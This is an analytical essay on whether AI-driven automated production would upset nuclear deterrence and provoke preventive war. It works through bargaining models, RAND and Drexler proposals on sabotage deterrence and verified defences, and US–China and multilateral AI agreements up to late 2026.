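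A country with nuclear weapons can deter an enemy with a larger economy if it has enough warheads that some would survive an attack and reach their targets. The number it needs stays the same if the enemy's economy grows fourfold, unless the enemy spends its new wealth on ways to destroy or intercept the warheads.

Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with a weaker army. Industrial superiority would still be an advantage against countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes too minor for a nuclear threat to be credible. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for instance, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, would therefore have more to fear from a rival's industrial explosion than the United States.

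Strong countries also lose wars that they could win if they were willing to sacrifice more. The United States has an economy more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's, yet it withdrew in 2021 after two decades of fighting, and the Taliban returned to power. Automation could make strong countries more willing to keep fighting, because voters might tolerate the loss of robots for much longer than the loss of soldiers. National security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, worry that AI will make war politically easier. But robots still wouldn't give an occupied population a government it accepted.

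Armed forces also need time to learn to use new weapons well. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. If the country with the two-year lead takes two years longer than its rival to turn new factories into working forces, its fourfold advantage in production gives it no advantage on the battlefield. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", which leaves decisions to commanders on the spot. Of these, only mass depends directly on how much a country can produce.

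Higher production may also help defenders more than attackers. Fearon guesses that better sensors and more firepower would favour the defence, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory. If so, a country might need much more than a fourfold advantage to conquer even a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

### Could mass production defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons would not protect a country that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, and swarms of drones the size of mice could sabotage its missiles before launch. If it still launched some missiles, the leader's factories could already have built thousands of interceptors for each one.

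If each shot's success were independent of the others, a large automated economy could easily afford enough interceptors to probably stop an attack of 300 warheads. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target. Firing twelve at each warhead would take 3,600 interceptors and give a 93% chance of stopping every warhead.

In practice the shots would not be independent. A decoy or sudden turn that fools one interceptor will probably fool others of the same design. If 1% of the warheads could evade that design, about three would get through however many interceptors the defender fired. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99% of some 300 missiles. That is an excellent result against conventional explosives, but the same rate against nuclear warheads could let through enough to destroy three cities.

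The other side would also adapt. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because of American missile defences. If sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, a country could move its missile submarines to a large lake, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy vessels could not reach them.

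A surprise attack would have to be close to perfect as well. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, and a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. Two guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez argue that AI could improve such a strike, but that it would still be extremely hard to make success nearly certain. They think a cyberattack is the most plausible method, because command bunkers can be 700 metres underground while the networks that connect them to the weapons are easier to reach. Fearon replies that countries can isolate these networks much more thoroughly than they do now. Nobody could test the whole attack in advance, so even a very capable AI might not be able to estimate the odds of success reliably.

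Mass production alone therefore seems unlikely to overcome a well-hidden nuclear force. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on scientific advances, which are harder to rule out. Pruet and colleagues describe a case in which AI makes research on underwater sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the ordinary rate, while navies would still be deploying submarines designed to evade today's sensors.

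Even unreliable defences could be dangerous. A country that feared losing its deterrent might build more warheads, spread them more widely or prepare to launch them sooner. Each step would make an accident or a panicked decision more likely.

### Why a rising rival can provoke war

War is destructive, so two countries can usually both do better by settling. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries ever fail to agree on such a split. One reason is that each may misjudge the other's strength or resolve, and both have an incentive to bluff.

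A shift in power can also lead to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong. The rising state would promise to be generous later if the other leaves it alone now. But the declining state knows that its rival will want to break the promise once it is stronger, and that no higher authority can enforce it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining can fail in this way if power shifts far and fast enough, even when both sides know each other's strength exactly.

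Suppose the stake is worth 1 per period to whoever holds it, and both states value each period's benefits at 0.9 times those of the period before. Holding the stake forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The declining state has a 0.5 probability of winning a war now but only 0.2 from the next period on, and the winner would keep the stake permanently.

- War now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the declining state, minus the cost of fighting.
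- Peace is worth at most about 2.8. The rising state can hand over the whole stake for this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it could expect 80% of the stake by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise to accept less. That leaves the other side with 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is worth 1.8 today.

The declining state therefore does better by fighting if war costs it less than 2.2. These probabilities match Binder's example if a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined forces. A state whose forces equal its rival's then has a 0.5 chance of winning, and one facing four times its own forces has a 0.2 chance. The table repeats the calculation for smaller shifts.

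| Rival's forces next period, compared with one's own | Chance of winning then | Most that peace is worth | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 times | 0.33 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 times | 0.40 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.03 times | 0.49 | 5.4 | It never pays |

A slower shift in power makes war less likely because the declining state loses little by waiting, and the rising state can compensate it along the way. When the rising state gains only 3% per period, the declining state would prefer peace even if war caused no losses. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause preventive war have been extremely rare. If one country's economy doubled every year while its rival's stood still, such shifts would happen every year or two.

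The estimate of 2.8 leaves out the rising state's losses in a later war, which it would make concessions to avoid. If war at any time would reduce each side's payoff by 1, peace would be worth up to 3.7 to the declining state and war would be worth 4, so it would still attack. If war would reduce each side's payoff by 1.5, peace would be worth up to 4.15 and war 3.5, so the declining state could do better by not attacking.

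Nuclear weapons can reverse the result by making war far more destructive. Suppose the declining state would lose 50 from nuclear retaliation, five times the full value of the stake. A 5% chance of retaliation then adds 2.5 to its expected losses from war, which is enough by itself to make peace the better choice. The declining state's own nuclear weapons also limit how much it can lose by waiting. If they let it keep 40% of the stake instead of 20%, peace is worth up to 4.6. But if it expected its rival's defences to make those weapons useless, it would have a reason to go to war while they still worked.

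Powell's model assumes that both sides know how power will shift. Kreps and colleagues disagree in their RAND collection about what happens when they don't. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries cannot tell how advanced their rivals' AI is, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Powell's result is a reason to prefer a gradual shift in power, but not a reason to prefer a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI.

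### RAND on attacks against AI projects

A state might attack a rival's AI project to prevent the shift in military power. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, analyses this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low. They think a state would be more likely to start a war to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

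One likely explanation is that a state with AGI would already know how useful it was, and might expect a quick victory. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, although some Americans urged it to.

RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four factors that it identifies:

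- how power is expected to shift
- how well each way of preventing the shift would work
- how much each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The risk of war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. Forecasts of an industrial explosion could therefore increase that risk, even if they prove wrong. Clark sees a dilemma, because governments can hardly prepare for powerful AI if nobody tells them about it.

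In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations among the options for an attack short of open war. Threats of retaliation may not deter a state that expects to avoid discovery, though an attack small enough to hide may also do little damage. Mueller adds that, rather than try to stop an American project, China might let American companies find the way to AGI, then copy their results and put them to use faster. That strategy would suit a country with China's manufacturing strength.

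RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It begins with a simple game between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. The result depends on the payoffs the author assigned to each choice. If sabotage carried a serious risk of nuclear war, cooperation could be the better choice.

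### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to make the threat of sabotage a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025). Sabotage could range from a cyberattack that quietly ruins a model's training to a missile strike on a data centre. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead.

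The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas MAIM requires a state to threaten to attack a rival that has attacked nobody. That makes preventive war part of the policy, and the target might retaliate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

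Rivals would also have to know when a project had become dangerous. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a breakthrough in AI software might happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China's intelligence services could probably follow technical progress in American projects. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they don't believe a project will succeed, they may see no reason to threaten it.

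Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side's AI projects are vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend instead that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that rivals would gain little by attacking it, for example by spreading computing across many protected sites. This would reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also remove the restraint on racing that MAIM is supposed to provide, because a country that was hard to sabotage could develop AI as fast as it liked.

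Automated industry would make sabotage less effective over time. If a country's industry doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back by only one year. Rivals who relied on sabotage would therefore have to act while the country's automation effort still depended on a few data centres, when its success would be hardest to predict.

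## Would abundance give states less reason to fight?

When two states divide a fixed supply of land or oil, each can gain only what the other loses. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler argues that AI could make the total a thousand times larger, and that states would then have less reason to fight over their shares. He made the same case in a 2018 talk with the same title. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" for futures that leave almost everyone better off than today, after the economic term "Pareto improvement", which is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

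Suppose two states each hold half of all resources and have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of a state's resources is worth the same to it. If total resources grow by 50%, a state that keeps its half ends up with 1.5 times what it has now, while one that takes 90% ends up with 2.7 times. Taking 90% therefore raises its utility about two and a half times as much as keeping half does. If the total grows a thousandfold, keeping half leaves the state with 1,000 times what it has now and taking 90% leaves it with 1,800 times, so taking 90% raises its utility only 9% more than keeping half does.

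Nearly all of the possible gain therefore comes from the growth rather than from a larger share. Drexler adds that a state that tries to take most of the total invites opposition and perhaps war, while one that accepts a fair share is more likely to get it.

### When a bid for dominance pays

Comparing both outcomes with today makes the larger share look unimportant. But a state deciding whether to gamble has to compare winning and losing with not gambling at all. Suppose it can try to take 90% of all resources, and ends up with 1% if it fails. The bid pays if the risk of failure is below

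(utility of 90% − utility of 50%) / (utility of 90% − utility of 1%)

With logarithmic utility and no growth, the top of the fraction is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the bottom is ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.50. The bid is worth making if the risk of failure is below 13%.

With logarithmic utility, abundance gives states less reason to fight only if fighting puts that abundance at risk. If resources grow a thousandfold in all three outcomes, the threshold is still 13%, because the growth adds the same amount of utility (ln 1,000, or 6.9) to each. If a failed bid also destroys the growth, the loser keeps 1% of today's total instead of 1% of a total a thousand times larger, and the threshold falls to about 5%.

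Drexler partly accepts this. He points out in a note that, under logarithmic utility, an increase in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as one from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would care far more about the first. His argument is stronger if the desire for resources levels off, as in the formula Q/(Q + 0.5), where Q is a state's resources as a multiple of today's total. Under this formula, a state's current resources put it halfway to complete satisfaction. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which a bid is still worthwhile.

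| Value of resources | No growth | Thousandfold growth whoever wins | Thousandfold growth, lost if the bid fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit is worth the same | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Each doubling is worth the same | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Value levels off | 23% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

If additional resources matter less to a state the more it already has, abundance gives it less reason to fight, even when nothing threatens its growth. This diminishing value seems plausible for food, housing and medicine. It is less plausible for a government that wants resources in order to be stronger than its rival, because the amount of weaponry it needs depends on how much the rival has.

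The argument also depends on how far ahead leaders look. AI Prospects' later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* specifies that they must face one large decision rather than a series of small ones. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, and a leader who thinks only about the next doubling has much less to lose. With logarithmic utility, the threshold for that leader is 11% instead of 5%.

### Relative gains

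A state may care about its share because its rival could turn wealth into weapons. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this objection to optimistic theories of cooperation in 1988. He wrote a state's utility from an agreement as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state worries about the gap between them. Suppose an agreement brings one state 4 and the other 6, and *k* is 3. The first state's utility is 4 − (3 × 2) = −2, so it refuses, even though the agreement would make it richer. If both gains were a thousand times larger, its utility would be −2,000, so it would still refuse. Dividing the gains more evenly would help. With the original gains, if the second state gave the first 0.5, the first state's utility would rise to 1.5 and it would accept.

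Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such worries matter much less when there are many states. If two states with 100 each gain 4 and 6, the first state's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to 49.5%. But if there are also eight other states with 100 each that gain nothing, the first state's share of all ten states' resources rises from 10% to 10.3%. Refusing the agreement would leave it weaker compared with most of the world. However, the competition in AI between the United States and China is fairly close to Grieco's case of two states.

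Robert Powell, whose later work on preventive war appears in the previous section, asked why states would care about relative gains. In his 1991 model, states want only to be as well off as possible, but a state that falls behind may have to fight an enemy that its own concessions strengthened. This danger prevents cooperation when the losses from war are small enough to make starting one worthwhile. States can accept unequal gains when those losses would be too large for either side to benefit from attacking.

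Powell's result seems the most useful of the three for judging Drexler's argument, because it ties the worry about unequal growth to military conditions that can change. Nuclear weapons make war between great powers very destructive, which should make unequal growth easier for states to accept. An automated army that could win with few losses to its owner would make it harder to accept.

### What growth cannot multiply

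States also fight over things that no factory can produce. Only one state can be the most powerful, and two governments cannot both rule the same island. Greater wealth also cannot settle a dispute over whether a country should be a democracy.

In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. He attributed 58% of the motives to standing (a state's rank and the respect others show it), 18% to security and only 7% to material interest. Another historian might have classified many of these wars differently, since land has often brought rulers both wealth and prestige. But even if the true share of material motives were several times higher, abundance would leave most of the motives in place.

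In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina fought over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants, and about 900 people died. Doubling both countries' economic output would not have changed the fact that only one of them could rule the islands.

Growth could even make such disputes more expensive. Suppose a government is willing to spend 1% of national output on winning a territory. If output grows a thousandfold, that 1% is ten times the country's entire output today. Its rival could spend more too, so neither would be closer to winning, but they would fight with far larger forces.

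Drexler thinks abundance would make unequal wealth easier to tolerate, because the poorer side would still live very well, but he acknowledges that the desire for power over others is "problematic".

### Prosperity, trade and war since 1870

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) offers some of the best-known evidence that prosperity makes war less likely. He studied pairs of countries in the second half of the twentieth century and found that rich neighbours were less likely than poor ones to have armed disputes, as were countries with open financial markets. But wealth made disputes between distant countries more likely, presumably because rich countries can afford to send forces overseas.

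Gartzke also argued that these economic factors, rather than democracy, explain why democracies rarely fight one another. Allan Dafoe and other critics found problems in his statistical analysis, and Dafoe reported in 2011 that democracy still appeared to reduce conflict after he corrected them. If democracy accounts for much of the peace between rich countries, growth might do little for peace in countries where automation left citizens with less power over their governments. Many of the richest countries in the data were also American allies facing the Soviet Union, which gave them another reason not to fight one another.

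Gartzke's explanation may not hold in an automated economy either. He reasoned that conquest has become less profitable because modern wealth depends less on land and minerals than on skills and finance, which an invader can't easily seize. An army that captured a car factory today would still need its engineers. If the factory were automated, an army that also held the mines and power stations supplying it might be able to run it without them, unless the former owners could disable the software remotely.

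The evidence on whether trade prevents war is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that traded more had fewer armed disputes, while Katherine Barbieri found more disputes among closely connected trading partners between 1870 and 1938. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and the European Union was Russia's largest trading partner when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Dale Copeland tries to reconcile the findings by arguing that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. If he is right, export controls on chips and rare earths are a bad sign, because they give leaders reason to expect less trade. Deep automation could also weaken any peaceful effect of trade, because a country whose machines could make nearly everything would lose less by cutting itself off.

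Prosperity also helps governments pay for wars. In *Long Cycles* (1988), Joshua Goldstein found that the great powers' deadliest wars since about 1500 tended to come late in long economic upswings, when governments could best afford them. Many economists doubt that such regular cycles exist, so this is weak evidence. No historical data covers growth anywhere near as fast as a doubling every year, and the existing data gives only modest support to the idea that such growth would bring peace.

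### Defences that rivals can inspect

Because a rich neighbour is dangerous only if it uses its wealth to attack, Drexler looks beyond abundance for ways to make an attack hopeless and preparations for one visible. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he proposes that rivals jointly use their greatly expanded implementation capacity to deploy defensive systems in enormous numbers, while inspections confirm that neither side is building forces for an attack.

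The defences could work even if they cost as much as the weapons they stop, or more. Drexler finds the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy attack and defence in roughly equal amounts. Suppose it takes three interceptors to stop one attack drone, and each interceptor costs as much as a drone. If both sides spend equally, the attacker wins. If an agreement allows only one attack drone for every ten interceptors, the defender can stop them all and have most of its interceptors left. This advantage depends on states keeping the agreement, because a state that broke it could build more drones for the same money.

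Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors might learn military secrets. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", which would reveal only the facts both sides had agreed to share. AI Prospects lists tools such as automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors may ask and how often, and access that requires several parties' permission. For example, an AI system might examine all of a factory's records and report only whether the factory had produced any missiles above an agreed range. Both sides would have to trust that system, so the method needs software that neither can secretly alter.

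*Coercive Cooperation* (2025) gives simple payoffs that can be used to estimate how reliable inspections would have to be. If both states cooperate, each gets 95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the aggressor gets 100 and the victim loses 100. If both seek domination, either could win 100 or lose 100. Drexler says that well-informed states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. By his numbers, though, each would do slightly better by cheating on a partner that cooperated.

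Fairly weak inspections could remove that temptation. Suppose a cheater that gets caught ends up in an arms race with an even chance of winning, which is worth 0 on average. Cheating is then worth less than 95 if inspectors catch more than 5% of cheaters. This assumes that winning is worth only 100, and Drexler concedes in a note that his figures may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering "sacred national soil". If winning were worth 200, inspectors would have to catch more than 70% of cheaters.

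Inspectors would also have to catch violations quickly. In an economy that doubles every year and spends a constant share of output on arms, a month's production adds about 6% to the stock of weapons, and six months' production adds 41%. If arms normally take 5% of industrial output, a state that could immediately switch all its other factories to making them would double its stock in under four weeks. No real economy could switch so completely, but inspectors would probably need to monitor civilian factories continuously as well as count weapons.

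### Jervis on the security dilemma

Drexler bases this part of his argument on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell forces meant for attack from those meant for defence.

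| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states can often satisfy both sides' needs |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Drexler thinks advanced AI could move the world from the most dangerous of these conditions to the most stable, because inspections would let states tell offensive forces from defensive ones and mass deployment would give defence the advantage.

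Missile defence shows why Drexler's plan may be harder than it sounds. An interceptor cannot attack anyone, but a state with enough interceptors could launch a nuclear strike and stop the weakened retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, and kept the weapons that let each destroy the other. Drexler's plan would instead expand defences, and would work only if both sides' defences improved at about the same pace. A state that finished its shield first could threaten the other without much fear of retaliation.

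Many automated weapons would also be hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since a drone that patrols a border can usually cross it. Inspectors might have to judge weapons by their range, location or software limits, and a state could change some of these shortly before an attack.

### How attack and defence scale

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more without any agreement, the extra investment favours the attacker at first but eventually favours the defender, at least in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. When both armies are small, the defender leaves gaps in a long border, and growth in both armies makes it easier for the attacker to break through a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth helps the defender.

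A simplified version of the software case shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. Attacker and defender search independently, each finds the same share of the flaws, and the defender repairs those it finds. If each finds 10%, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to nine if each finds 90%, and to one if each finds 99%.

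If conflict in general follows this pattern, abundance could eventually make attacks fail even without mass inspections. But states might first go through a period in which more investment helps attackers, without knowing how long it would last. New software also adds flaws, which could keep the defender from ever finding nearly all of them.

The pattern is least reassuring for weapons that do terrible damage if even one gets through. Stopping 99% of the warheads in a nuclear attack may not be enough. An engineered virus could be similar, since it spreads after the first infection. Drexler suggests that AI could prevent such an attack by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere, but admits that surveillance on that scale could be dystopian.

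### The order of events

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler predicts the rough order in which the necessary capabilities would arrive, but not the dates. Provably secure software would come first, because AI is already good at programming and proving theorems. Structured transparency would follow, then greatly expanded production, then rapid deployment of new systems. Verified defences would come last because they depend on all the others.

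This order is a weakness in the plan, because states would be able to mass-produce weapons before they could rely on verified defences. If the gap lasted three years and industry doubled every year, productive capacity would grow eightfold while the danger was greatest. But secure software and inspection tools would already be available when the gap began, and states could use them to agree on limits during it.

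Drexler expects governments to keep competing for now and proposes that they prepare for a "late pivot" to cooperation. Analysts would work out defensive systems and inspection methods in advance, and experts from rival countries would compare plans in unofficial talks. Leaders would then have an alternative ready when the risks of competition became alarming enough. Arms makers and intelligence agencies need not oppose the pivot, since they would get the work of building and checking the defences.

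A state that saw the benefits first could also pressure its rival to cooperate, which Drexler calls coercive cooperation. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threatening to punish a rival and warning it of what will happen anyway. Warning that an arms race could destroy both countries is less provocative than threatening to destroy the rival. The rival may still suspect a trick, particularly if the state warning it is building up its own forces.

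The sympathetic essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls this approach "strategic judo" because Drexler tries to change what states want to do instead of asking them to act against their interests. It also lists questions he says little about, including how a world with such capabilities could go badly wrong and which technical or policy work would be most valuable now.

### Uncertainty about who would win

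Until defences are ready, Drexler relies heavily on uncertainty to restrain states. Nobody can predict how fast AI will advance, which weapons it will make possible or how they will perform in battle. States may not know what their rivals already know. For example, the Chinese hacking operation that American officials call Volt Typhoon had access to US infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Given the payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation*, a state that has the option of cooperating should gamble on domination only if it is more than 97.5% sure of winning.

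Uncertainty prevents war when it makes both sides doubt they would win, but it can also let both be optimistic enough to fight. In the bargaining example from the previous section, two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects a net gain of 60 from fighting. No division of the territory can give both sides 60, so they may fight.

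Losing the uncertainty could also be dangerous. Drexler warns that a state convinced it was losing the AI race might take extreme measures. For instance, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. The attacker would be betting that its rival would respond in kind rather than destroy cities. This is a form of preventive war, most tempting just before the rival's lead became too large to overcome.

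### Agreements by late 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than Drexler proposes. At a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Such channels can stop an accident from turning into a war, but they put no limits on what either side builds.

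Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration stayed open for signature, and the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but has one fewer company. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating advanced models, ways to shut models down, and shared warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no limits on weapons or military production. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that neither the United States nor China signed and that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk.

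Verified defences would require governments to check one another's claims, and common evaluation methods and incident reports could give them some practice. But the United States and China, whose rivalry matters most, disagree about global rules. In November, Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

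On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He made the appeal at a summit in Barbados, where he called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

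Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries at least a basic level of computing power. This comes closer than anything in the Paris Call to Drexler's idea of giving everyone a stake in the growth, though it would share only a very small part of what an automated economy would produce.
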